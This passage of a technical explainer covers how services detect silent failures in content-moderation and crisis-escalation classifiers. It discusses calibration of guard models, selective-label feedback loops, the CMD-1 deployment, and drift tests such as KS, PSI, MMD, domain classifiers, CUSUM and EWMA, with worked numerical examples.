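Neural networks can also be overconfident because many use ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that such networks almost always make confident predictions on inputs far from their training data. A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into regions and applies a different linear function in each. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains that when an input *x* is multiplied by a growing number *t*, *tx* eventually stays in one region, where the output is *tVx* + *a* for a fixed matrix *V* and vector *a*. The output then grows with *t*, and the final step turns a large output into a score near 0 or 1.

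This result doesn't carry over directly to text. Modern language models rescale their internal vectors at every layer, so the vectors for a strange message can't be arbitrarily far from those for the training data. Experiments provide better evidence about text classifiers.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. For several models, most predictions had a confidence between 90% and 100%. The team grouped predictions by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, called the *expected calibration error*. For the best model on user messages, this error averaged 14.4 percentage points. On messages written to get around a chatbot's safeguards, the same model had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9 percentage points. So a classifier can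 sort unusual messages like these well even when its confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. These models are at least two years old, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

OpenAI described a related problem with ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most*. The system let through some content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity. OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds, which works for messages that score just below the cut-off. Catching a message that scores 0.007 would require a threshold so low that the gate would also escalate a large share of ordinary traffic.

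### Retraining on escalated messages

Many services retrain their gate on reviewers' verdicts, but reviewers open only escalated messages, so the gate's past decisions determine which labels the next version learns from. Researchers call these *selective labels*, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation among the fields where they occur. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical statisticians had studied a closely related problem, *verification bias*, since at least 1983. It arises when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they select for a definitive test.

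In the changed month, reviewers label 24,730 messages and find 4,850 that are high-risk. Only 100 of these, or 2.1%, are of the new kind, although the new kind makes up 16.7% of all high-risk messages. These 100 scored highest among the 1,000 high-risk messages of the new kind, so they probably resemble the older kinds more than the other 900 do.

The labels are worse if developers add unopened messages to the training data and assume they are ordinary. The 900 missed messages then get the wrong label and outnumber the correctly labeled ones nine to one. A classifier trained on this data would learn that this kind of message is usually ordinary, and next month it might catch fewer than 10% of them.

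Testing the new gate on the same labels won't reveal the problem. Reviewers opened only messages that scored above the old threshold, so every high-risk message in the set did too, and the old gate's recall on this set is 100%. A team that believed this figure might raise the threshold to save reviewers work.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) includes a small example in which retraining gives the worst possible result, even though the population never changes. In a gate version of the example, every message is high-risk, and a feature *x* is −1 for 90% of messages and 1 for the other 10%. The score is 1/(1 + e^(−*θx*)), where *θ* can be anything from 0 to, say, 5, and the threshold is 0.5.

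With labels for every message, training would choose *θ* = 0, which scores them all 0.5, so the gate would escalate every one. But if the service starts with any positive *θ*, the gate escalates only the messages with *x* = 1. Reviewers confirm that all of these are high-risk, so retraining pushes *θ* up to 5. The remaining 90% now score 0.007, so nobody opens them. The example is artificial, since this classifier cannot give both groups a high score. It proves that the loop can fail this badly but doesn't show how often that happens.

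To limit the damage, Valdrighi and colleagues suggest setting bounds on the probability that each unlabelled example is positive, then training for the worst case within those bounds. In a simulated lending task, a model trained this way performed nearly as well as one trained with all the labels. A crisis line would have more trouble using this method on a new kind of message, because it would have little basis for setting narrow bounds.

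The loop is weaker when the gate catches some of the new messages. Retraining on a hundred labelled examples a month might be enough for the classifier to find more, and an attentive reviewer might notice the pattern before then. If the gate catches none, reviewers never produce a label that could correct the gate.

Fine-tuning on labelled messages can greatly improve a classifier. In tests reported by *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), it raised the F1 of Llama Guard 3, an open guard model, from 69.9 to 90.5 on unsafe messages. The paper also warns that training a model on new risks can make it worse at detecting old ones, so a service needs to keep labelled examples of both.

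### CMD-1 in live use

CMD-1 is one of the few crisis gates with detailed published results from live use. It ran at Cerebral, an American online mental-health provider whose patients send chat messages about everything from appointments to suicidal thoughts. A filter first checks each message for 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness" and "feel terrible", and treats a message with none of them as ordinary. A logistic regression model then scores the messages that contain at least one, using single words and phrases of up to five words. Every ten minutes, the system posts new messages that score above a threshold to a Slack channel, where crisis specialists review them.

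Labellers found only 17 crises among 596 random messages that had passed the filter, so the team then labelled 606 messages from patients with a recorded crisis, mostly sent in the days before it, and found 365 more. About 95% of the labelled crises therefore came from patients whose crises the response team already knew about, and every labelled message contained a term from the filter. Crises made up 32% of the combined set. The team held back 40% of the set as a historical test, then retrained the classifier on all of it before the live trial in October 2022.

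| | Historical test | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 481 | 102,471 |
| Share that were crises | 32% | 0.55% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.975 |
| Recall | 0.99 | 0.975 |
| Specificity | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| Precision | 0.35 | 0.66 |

A specificity of 0.12 means the gate escalated 88% of the ordinary messages in the historical test. In live use, it escalated about 3% of the ordinary messages that passed the filter. Counting all ordinary messages, daily specificity was between 0.994 and 0.999. Crises made up 5.4% of the live messages that passed the filter, so if the historical error rates had held, precision would have been about 6% instead of 66%. The historical test predicted live performance poorly, though in this case it erred on the safe side by underestimating the gate's performance.

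Swaminathan and colleagues think the historical test was harder because many of its ordinary messages came from patients a few days away from a crisis. This is plausible, but two of their supporting figures are puzzling. The median live score of an ordinary message was 0.019, above the stated threshold of 0.01. If both numbers are right, the gate should have escalated more than half of the ordinary messages it scored. They also report that AUC dropped to 0.82 when they randomly removed ordinary live messages to match the historical share of crises. AUC compares one crisis with one ordinary message at a time, so removing ordinary messages at random should hardly change it.

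Daily recall in live use ranged from 0.89 to 1.00. With 17 or 18 crises a day, two misses lower recall to about 0.89, so chance alone could explain the worst days. Among patients aged 18 to 21, whose slang the team thought might cause trouble, recall was 0.976. But this group sent only about 40 crisis messages, so the 95% interval is wide, from 0.871 to 0.999.

The team found 17 misses. The classifier had scored 13 of them too low. The filter had stopped the other 4 before they reached the classifier, because its list lacked phrases they used, such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist". Lowering the classifier's threshold would not have caught those 4.

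Bluesky's automated image moderation has a similar weakness. Singh and colleagues examined 36 harmful posts that it had missed. Of these, 22 had scores somewhat below a threshold. For the other 14, the image classifier had given high scores to categories that Bluesky's rules did not use.

CMD-1's published miss count is uncertain. A table in the paper lists 28 crises among the 92,676 messages that the filter stopped, but the paper's analysis of misses lists only 4. The filter's reported recall of 0.993 also implies 4, since 529 crises passed through it and 529/533 is 0.993. The overall crisis rate of 0.55% fits 28 slightly better. The whole system's recall is 96.8% if the filter missed 4 crises and 92.6% if it missed 28.

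Both figures also depend on how the team labelled the messages that CMD-1 did not escalate. Specialists labelled every escalated message by pressing a button in Slack, but nobody systematically labelled the rest. Cerebral's policy required staff to pass any crisis message to the specialists, who recorded the ones CMD-1 had missed in a spreadsheet. The team presumed that the remaining unescalated messages were ordinary. Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024) explains that people reviewed the missed crises as part of routine chat support.

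This is better than most services manage, but a crisis that both CMD-1 and the support staff missed counts as a correct decision. If there were 50 such crises, recall would be about 88.5%. Some crises are probably hard for both to recognise because they contain no familiar phrase or obvious threat. Only a random audit of the remaining messages could show how many both missed.

### When the classifier's input changes

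A gate can also fail when the messages stay the same. Many gates are small classifiers that score an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model produces from each message. If the service updates the language model but keeps the old classifier, the classifier receives different numbers for the same message.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this change in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They took 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic, and used two Qwen language models to convert them into embeddings of 896 or 1,024 numbers. They trained a logistic regression on 7,000 comments and set aside 2,000 for testing. Then they altered the test embeddings by increasing amounts, rescaled each one to a length of 1, and ran the original classifier on them. In the main experiment, they altered the embeddings by adding random noise with standard deviation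 σ to every number.

The classifier's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90 on unaltered embeddings. It fell by less than 5% while σ was below 0.01, but at σ = 0.028 it was 0.4975, no better than guessing. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the classifier's errors had a confidence above 0.8.

Confidence stays high because it depends on how far the total *s* is from zero, in either direction. Adding noise to an embedding adds a random amount to *s*. This often changes the sign of *s*, and with it the predicted class, but does not bring *s* closer to zero on average. A toxic comment whose *s* was 2 might now have an *s* of −2, and the classifier would be just as confident in the wrong answer.

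Judging by the figures Sahoo and colleagues report, monitoring average confidence probably can detect such a failure reliably, although they conclude that it cannot. Confidence in a two-way choice lies between 0.5 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.25, and the average over 2,000 comments has a standard error of at most 0.006. A fall of 0.12 is about 20 times that maximum. A team that compared average confidence with its earlier level would easily notice the fall, but might think it minor even though the classifier had stopped working.

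The altered embeddings were also less similar to the originals than the paper suggests. It describes σ = 0.02 as a turn of about 1 degree, but adding noise of that size to each of the embedding's 896 numbers turns it by about 31 degrees, because the noise has a total length of about 0.6 and the embedding has a length of 1. The paper also reports a collapse when the team shifted every embedding in the same direction. That is hard to explain, because such a shift should change all the scores by nearly the same amount and barely affect their order, and therefore AUC.

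The team acknowledges that real model updates may change embeddings in other ways. The experiment is a good reason to test a classifier on labelled messages after every update, but its results can't be used to predict how much damage a particular update will do.

In the example service, this failure would probably be easier to notice than the new kind of message, because random noise spreads out the scores of all 995,000 ordinary messages and many more of them would cross the threshold. If the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 10%, reviewers would have more than 3,000 messages to open each day instead of about 820.

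## Comparing recent messages with a reference sample

A service doesn't know which unopened messages are high-risk, but it has the text and score of every one, so it can test whether recent messages differ from older ones without labelling any. Staff set aside a *reference sample* of messages from a period when they knew the gate was working. They turn each message into a score or an embedding, compute the distance between the reference sample and a recent sample, and check whether that distance is larger than chance would produce.

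Two random samples from the same traffic never match exactly, so there is always some distance between them. For some measures, statisticians have worked out how large that distance tends to be. For others, a *permutation test* can estimate it. A program pools both samples, splits the messages at random into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If 20 of those random splits give a distance at least as large as the original one, the *p-value* is about 0.02. A test at the 5% level treats any p-value below 0.05 as a shift, so it gives a false alarm in about 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed. If the service repeats the test every day, the chance of at least one false alarm grows.

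The reference sample stays fixed, because comparing each month only with the previous one could miss a gradual change that looks small every month. The sample should also cover the same hours and seasons as the recent messages, or the test will mostly detect routine differences, such as those between summer and exam season.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on scores

The simplest comparison uses the gate's own scores. Let *F*ₚ(*z*) be the share of reference messages that score *z* or lower, and *F*_q(*z*) the same share for recent messages. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic* is the largest gap between the two at any score:

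*D* = max over *z* of |*F*ₚ(*z*) − *F*_q(*z*)|.

If 80% of reference messages and 74% of recent ones score 0.10 or lower, and the gap is no wider at any other score, *D* is 0.06. With *n* messages in each sample, *D* exceeds about √(3.69/*n*) by chance in 5% of comparisons (3.69 is the natural logarithm of 2/0.05). That limit is 0.061 for samples of 1,000 and 0.043 for samples of 2,000, so this shift would be detected with samples of 2,000 but narrowly missed with samples of 1,000.

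The test is fast and needs few choices, but it is poor at detecting changes near the top of the scale, where a gate's threshold usually lies. If the share of escalated messages doubled from 2.5% to 5%, the two cumulative distributions would differ by only 0.025 at the threshold, and a KS test would need about 6,000 messages in each sample to detect the change. Comparing the number of escalations would detect it with 1,000 messages in each sample, where the counts would be 25 and 50.

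A KS test also misses any change that doesn't affect the scores. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, published in 2026, tested a detector of AI-written text on 10,000 samples from ten subject areas that it had not been trained on. The detector gave 99.4% of them a score of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, so nobody could tell from the scores that the texts were unfamiliar.

### The population stability index

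Banks often monitor credit scores with the *population stability index* (PSI). Analysts divide the scores into bins, often ten, and compare the share of reference messages *p*ᵢ with the share of recent messages *q*ᵢ in each bin:

PSI = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) ln(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

Suppose each of ten bins held 10% of the reference messages. If one bin now holds 15% and the other nine split the rest equally, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.023. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no important change and a value above 0.25 means a large one.

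This rule works poorly for an escalation gate. With two bins, escalated and not escalated, a doubling of escalations from 2.5% to 5% gives a PSI of only 0.018, so the dashboard would show a stable population while reviewers had twice as much to read. The rule also ignores sample size, although a PSI of 0.05 could easily occur by chance with 200 messages and is very unlikely to with 200,000. The index also cannot detect changes within a bin.

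### Maximum mean discrepancy on embeddings

A test on embeddings can detect a change of subject even when the scores stay the same. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) relies on a *kernel*, a function *k*(*a*, *b*) that measures how similar two embeddings are. A common choice is exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The constant σ sets what counts as distant. With *x* and *x*′ for two reference messages and *y* and *y*′ for two recent ones,

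MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

If the average similarity is 0.8 between messages within each sample and 0.3 between messages from different samples, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.0. If the average similarity between samples is also 0.8, MMD² is zero. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

MMD depends on the embedding. If the language model places "I've stopped taking my heart pills" next to "I've run out of my heart pills", the kernel treats the two as nearly the same message. MMD also produces a single number, which doesn't show what changed. Because it compares every pair of messages, two samples of a million messages each would require about two trillion comparisons.

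### A classifier that tells old messages from new

A service can also train a second classifier, called a *domain classifier*, to predict whether a message comes from the reference sample or the recent one. Staff train it on half of each sample and test it on the other half. If nothing has changed, its accuracy should be about 50%. With 2,000 test messages, the standard deviation of the accuracy is 1.1 percentage points, so an accuracy of 53% would be good evidence of a shift.

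AUC can also measure the distance between two collections of text. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) trains a small neural network from scratch to separate the two collections, then uses its AUC on held-out text as the distance.

Unlike MMD, a domain classifier also ranks the recent messages by how different they look from the old ones, so staff can read the most different ones first. But it will use any difference that helps tell the two sets apart, including "Happy New Year" or a signature that a new phone app adds to every text.

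*Drift detection on Amazon reviews*, an example from the software library Alibi Detect, uses both methods to compare one sample of 1,000 product reviews with a second sample of 1,000. When both samples came from the same pool, the p-values in two runs were 0.205 and 0.898 for MMD and 0.644 and 0.697 for a domain classifier. When every review in the second sample had four stars, the p-values were 0.000 both times for MMD and 0.006 and 0.003 for the classifier. This was an easy test because the whole second sample had shifted. The four-star reviews also came from a different part of the dataset, so the rating may not have been the only difference.

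None of these methods can detect concept shift when the messages stay the same. For example, widening a service's escalation policy does not immediately change any of the four distances.

### Tests on images

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) published the best-known comparison of these methods in *Failing Loudly*. They used two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of animals and vehicles. They altered the test images in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing part of one class, and varied the share of images affected. They measured how often each method detected the change at the 5% significance level, using between 10 and 10,000 images.

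In the best combination, Rabanser and colleagues ran a separate KS test on each of the ten class probabilities that an ordinary image classifier gives a picture. Ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, so they applied the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests and here requires a p-value below 0.005. This method detected 47% of the shifts with 100 images and 79% with 10,000. A domain classifier detected 21% and 67% at the same sample sizes. The team ran MMD on no more than 1,000 images because of the computation it requires. With 1,000 images, the best version of MMD detected 61% of shifts, compared with 70% for the KS tests.

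The share of images affected made a large difference to the KS tests on class probabilities:

| Share of images changed | Detected with 100 images | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

The team concluded that a 10% share was hard to detect this way and that methods for spotting individual outliers might work better. In the example service's changed month, the 1,000 messages about stopping heart pills made up only 0.1% of the total.

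The winning method also loses much of its advantage on a gate, which sorts messages into two classes and gives each message a single score. That score carries less information than ten class probabilities, and applying the method to it is the same as running the KS test already described.

Some of the shifts that the tests found did not hurt the classifier. The standard split of the digit collection into training and test images is supposed to be random, but a KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ because those in the training set leaned slightly to the right. Another harmless shift occurred in a collection where the classifier had learned to recognise objects from one side and the new photographs showed the other.

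To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the examples that a domain classifier scores as most typical of the new data, then checking the original model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this meant labelling 0.1% to 1% of the images.

### Tests on text

Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time*, tested a method called DriftLens on text, images and speech. It records only the mean vector *μ* and covariance matrix Σ of the reference embeddings, after reducing each embedding to 150 numbers. It does the same for each window of recent messages and computes the *Fréchet distance*,

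‖*μ*_b − *μ*_w‖² + Tr(Σ_b + Σ_w − 2√(Σ_bΣ_w)),

where b stands for the reference (baseline) and w for the window. The first term grows when the average embedding moves, and the second when the spread changes. To set the alarm level, DriftLens draws 10,000 random windows from data without a shift and takes the distance that only 1% of them exceed. It works in under 0.2 seconds even with a reference sample of 500,000, but it ignores any change that leaves the mean and covariance alone.

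For the text tests, Greco and colleagues trained a classifier on some topics and then mixed in texts on a topic absent from its training data. The new topic was science and technology in AG News, a collection of news articles, and recreation in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from old internet forums. The table gives the share of 1,000-text windows that set off an alarm, using BERT embeddings.

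| Collection | Method | No new topic | 5% new | 10% new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | KS | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| AG News | MMD | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| AG News | DriftLens | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| 20 Newsgroups | KS | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 Newsgroups | MMD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 Newsgroups | DriftLens | 16% | 78% | 100% |

DriftLens did much better than the older tests, though part of the gap probably comes from the setup. On 20 Newsgroups, KS and MMD raised an alarm for every window, even those with no new topic. Their reference texts came from the classifier's training data, and a neural network often produces different embeddings for texts it was trained on than for new ones. DriftLens also took its baseline from training data, but it set its alarm level on separate test data, which would account for most of that difference. A service can avoid the problem by drawing its reference sample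 from messages that weren't used to train the gate.

MMD's lack of false alarms on AG News also looks suspicious, because a test at the 5% level should occasionally give one. The researchers had balanced the topics in every window, so the windows varied less than random samples would. A permutation test doesn't account for this and may have set the threshold too high. Real traffic is not balanced, which Greco and colleagues list as a limitation.

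Results also depended on the language model. When 5% of the texts in a window were new, DriftLens with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, detected them in 47% of the AG News windows but only 7% of the 20 Newsgroups windows.

*ASK-NN*, published in 2026, introduces a test based on each embedding's nearest neighbours. It reports that the original version's false-alarm rate could differ from the chosen level on real text, but that a corrected version stayed close to it. A service can check the false-alarm rate of any of these methods by running it on pairs of random samples from a period with no known shift and counting the alarms.

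### A monitor in production

*Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) describes an embedding monitor that had been running for 18 months on a commercial platform. Most of the team worked for Fiddler AI, which sells the platform.

The monitor extends the idea of bins to embeddings. An algorithm called k-means divides the reference embeddings into *k* clusters, each with a centre. The monitor assigns every recent message to the nearest centre, which gives a share *p*ᵢ of reference messages and a share *q*ᵢ of recent ones for each cluster. It then computes the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*,

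½ Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ), where *m*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ + *q*ᵢ)/2.

For small changes this is about one-eighth of the PSI.

One customer, an online design platform, used the monitor on its search queries. Each day the monitor compared new queries with a reference sample of 500,000, covering 1.3 million new queries over two and a half months. In the fifth week the divergence rose and stayed up. Most of the rise came from one cluster of gibberish and non-English queries. The cause was a change in how the company's own software processed such queries.

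Detecting this shift was useful, and the clusters made it much easier to trace. But the vendor chose this one success, and Gupta and colleagues do not report how many alarms were false or how many shifts the monitor missed.

In their tests, sensitivity stopped improving somewhere between 6 and 10 clusters. Those tests used large shifts, such as a sample with 60% of its texts from one category, so ten may not be the right number for a service looking for a rare topic. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) tests such methods on an online retailer's table of 137.5 million rows and describes their behaviour at that scale as unresolved.

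### Whether a detected shift means lost accuracy

A shift alarm is more useful if shifts usually come with worse performance. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, looked for this link in 239,246 hospital admissions from 2008 to 2019. They measured how much the records differed from year to year and grouped similar years together. Separately, they trained a model on each year's records to predict deaths in hospital, tested each model on every year, and grouped the years by the models' performance.

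Both analyses split the years into an earlier and a later group. The split came after 2014 for the records and after 2013 for the recall of one type of model. Fisher's exact test, which checks whether two groupings agree more than chance would explain, gave p-values of 0.02 or 0.03 for nearly every measure. The main cause of the split was the hospital's switch to a new edition of the international diagnosis codes. Models generally did best on years that used the same edition as their training data.

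The p-values overstate the evidence because the test treats 12 consecutive years as independent. If two unrelated series each had one break, equally likely in any of the 11 gaps between years, the breaks would fall within a year of each other about 26% of the time. The dates of admission are also uncertain by up to a year. The link is still believable because the change in codes explains both breaks. But the study analysed a single event after it happened, and it doesn't show that an alarm in 2014 would have predicted how much accuracy the models were about to lose. Fernández-Narro and colleagues reasonably call the shift a "potential indicator".

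The closest evidence for text comes from an Amazon study, *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (Khaki, Aditya and colleagues, 2023). Over about three years, the researchers followed a classifier that recognises sentences about shopping. Each month they computed the MMD between its development data and the new sentences, and compared it with the classifier's AUC. The correlation was −0.65, so AUC tended to be lower when the distance was larger, and MMD accounted for about 43% of the monthly variation in AUC. But the distance rose over the period while AUC fell, and any two series with opposite trends will be negatively correlated. Comparing month-to-month changes would have been a stronger test.

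Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model. They distinguish changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data, since either can cause the same shift. In the two clearest real-world detections here, the search queries and the hospital records, the shift came from changes in how an organisation processed or coded its data, not from people with a new kind of problem.

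### Why a small share of new messages is hard to detect

Suppose a share *e* of recent messages is new and the rest come from the same distribution as before. If *F*ᵣ(*z*) is the share of the new messages that score *z* or lower, then

*F*_q(*z*) = (1 − *e*)*F*ₚ(*z*) + *e F*ᵣ(*z*), and so *F*ₚ(*z*) − *F*_q(*z*) = *e*[*F*ₚ(*z*) − *F*ᵣ(*z*)].

If *e* is the fraction of recent messages that are new, the KS distance *D* between reference and recent messages is *e* times the distance between old and new messages. *D* can't exceed *e*, because the distance between old and new messages is at most 1, which it reaches when their scores don't overlap. Setting *e* equal to the chance limit √(3.69/*n*) gives *n* = 3.69/*e*². With one new message in a thousand, each sample must therefore contain about 3.7 million messages.

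The example service would take almost four months to collect that many. By then it would have received about 3,700 of the new messages and missed about 3,300 of them. A much larger reference sample would reduce the number of recent messages needed, but only to 1.8 million.

This is the best case for the KS test, in which every new message scores higher than every old one. A rule that flagged any score above the previous maximum would then catch the first new message. In the changed month, the new messages produced only 80 extra escalations in a million, a gap of 0.00008 at the threshold. If the gap is no wider at other scores, a KS test would need about 580 million messages in each sample, or 48 years of traffic. If the gate scores the new messages as it scores ordinary ones, the gap is zero and the test can't detect them with any amount of data.

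Embeddings can separate messages that the scores do not, but a small share of new messages is still diluted by the rest. MMD is the distance between the average reference message and the average recent message in a space defined by the kernel. If a new kind of message makes up a share *e* of the recent sample and the rest is unchanged, MMD is *e* times what it would be if the new kind made up the whole sample, and MMD² is *e*² times. The random variation in the estimate of MMD² falls in proportion to 1/*n*, so the number of messages needed grows as 1/*e*², as it does for KS.

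On AG News, MMD detected a 10% share of new texts every time with windows of 2,000 texts. A share of 0.1% is a hundred times smaller, so similar performance would take roughly 10,000 times as many texts, or 20 million, along with a much larger reference sample. DriftLens detected a 5% share almost every time with 1,000 texts. Its distance also shrinks roughly as *e*² for small shifts, so it might need 2.5 million texts to detect a 0.1% share as reliably.

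A domain classifier does no better if the service looks only at its accuracy. Even if it recognised every new message, it could only guess about the rest, so its accuracy would be 50.05%. Distinguishing that from 50% takes about 3.8 million test messages. The classifier's ranking could still be useful, because the new messages might be near the top. But the classifier would have to learn a pattern from one training example in a thousand, and a person would then have to read the messages it ranks highest.

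Large changes that do little harm are far easier to detect than small changes that do more. In the earlier example, Spanish messages grew to 2% of traffic. A test that separated the languages perfectly would need only about 9,200 messages in each sample to detect this, less than a third of a day's traffic. That shift adds about 35 misses a month. The messages about heart pills add 900, but the same test would probably not detect them. The strength of an alarm is therefore a poor guide to how many people are in danger, and the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the gate still works.

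### Testing within topics, languages or user groups

A service can reduce the dilution by running a separate test on each group of similar messages. Suppose it sorts its traffic into 50 topics, and the 1,000 new messages all fall into a medication topic that usually receives 19,000 messages a month. The new messages make up 5% of that group instead of 0.1% of the traffic. If their scores did not overlap with those of the old messages, a single KS test would need only about 1,500 messages in each sample to detect the shift.

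Fifty tests at the 5% level would give two or three false alarms in each round. The Bonferroni correction lowers the level for each test to 0.1%, which modestly increases the number of messages needed, to about 3,000. Overlap between the scores has a much larger effect. If the largest gap between the old and new score distributions were 0.3 instead of 1, the test would need about 34,000 messages, more than the 20,000 the group receives in a month.

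Counting the messages in each topic may work better than testing their scores. A rise from 19,000 to 20,000 messages between two months is about five times the standard deviation expected from random sampling. But the number of people asking about medication also changes with the flu season, the news and the clinic's opening hours, so a 5% rise might be normal. The service would have to measure how much each topic usually varies, which takes at least a year of records if the variation is seasonal.

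Grouping can also help a service find where a model has become less accurate. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes tests for subgroups in which performance has fallen, with an option to ignore falls too small to matter. In one trial, the method used embeddings of online comments to detect drops in accuracy on them. But measuring accuracy requires labels for recent messages, and a gate's operator has few labels for messages that weren't escalated.

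Grouping makes the new messages easier to detect only if they are concentrated in a few groups. They may not be, because staff choose the groups before they know what the new kind of message is, and a clustering algorithm sets its boundaries using old messages. If the 1,000 new messages were spread evenly over 50 topics of 20,000 messages each, every topic would receive 20, or 0.1%, the same share as without grouping. The service would then be running 50 tests with no better chance of detecting them.

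## Raising an alarm from a continuous stream

If a service runs a test at the 5% level every day and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%, assuming the days are independent. Staff who investigate one or two false alarms a month will probably stop taking alarms seriously.

The same thing happens when a team repeatedly checks one test while adding data to it. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. They calculated a lower bound on the probability of heads, using a method that should give a wrong bound in 10% of runs. The bound met that target when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen in advance, but when they checked it repeatedly, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon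 passed 10%.

For 30 daily tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level of each test from 5% to 0.17%. A monitor with no end date has to divide the 5% among infinitely many tests, so the levels must shrink over time. One scheme gives day *i* a level of 0.05 × 6/(π²*i*²), which adds up to 5% over all days. By day 30 the level is 0.003%, so the monitor becomes less sensitive the longer it runs.

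### Calibrating a threshold on quiet traffic

A service can instead set its alarm threshold using past traffic. Staff run the monitor on many stretches of traffic with no known shift, record its highest value in each, and choose a threshold that only 5% of these maximums exceed. This accounts for both the repeated checks and the overlap between successive windows of messages.

The resulting false-alarm rate applies only to stretches of the same length. If a threshold gives a false alarm in 5% of weeks, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. Setting the threshold also requires many stretches. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) takes the highest value from each of 50 streams and uses the 97th percentile of those values, which depends almost entirely on the top two. A service with two years of records has only 24 separate months.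 It can create more by resampling, but it should resample whole days or weeks, because shuffling individual messages removes the daily and weekly patterns and makes the threshold too low.

### Cumulative sums and weighted averages

A daily test ignores how close the previous day came to an alarm. The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small excesses until they become convincing. Let *x*ₜ be the day's value minus its usual average, divided by its usual standard deviation. Starting from *S*₀ = 0,

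*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*),

and the monitor raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* is usually half the smallest shift worth detecting. Because the sum can't go below zero, a long quiet period doesn't delay a later alarm.

Here is a run with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4, where *x*ₜ could be the standardised number of escalations each day:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
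|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*ₜ | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| *S*ₜ | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.1 |

The alarm comes on day 8, although no single day was even two standard deviations above average.

Raising *h* reduces false alarms but delays detection. If the daily values are independent and normally distributed, *h* = 4 gives a false alarm about every 340 days and detects a lasting rise of one standard deviation after about 8 days. Raising *h* to 5 increases these times to about 940 and 10 days. The longer delay is worth accepting because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with *h*, while the delay grows only linearly.

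The trade-off is much worse for small shifts. In the changed month, the messages about stopping heart pills add about 80 escalations, or 2.7 a day. Random variation gives the daily count a standard deviation of about 28, so the rise is only 0.09 standard deviations. With *k* = 0.5, the sum would keep falling back to zero. If staff lowered *k* to half the size of the shift and set *h* for one false alarm a year, the alarm would take about 144 days on average. By then the gate would have missed about 4,300 of the new messages.

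The *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) also carries evidence forward, but gradually forgets it:

*Z*ₜ = *λx*ₜ + (1 − *λ*)*Z*ₜ₋₁.

With *λ* = 0.05, today's value has a weight of 5%, yesterday's has 4.75%, and the last 14 days together have about half the total. Averaging reduces the standard deviation to √(*λ*/(2 − *λ*)), or 0.16, times the daily standard deviation. A common rule raises an alarm at three of these smaller standard deviations, which equals 0.48 daily standard deviations. After a lasting rise of one daily standard deviation, the average value of *Z*ₜ would cross that line on day 13. A smaller *λ* is better for detecting small, lasting shifts but reacts more slowly to big jumps.

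### Betting against no change

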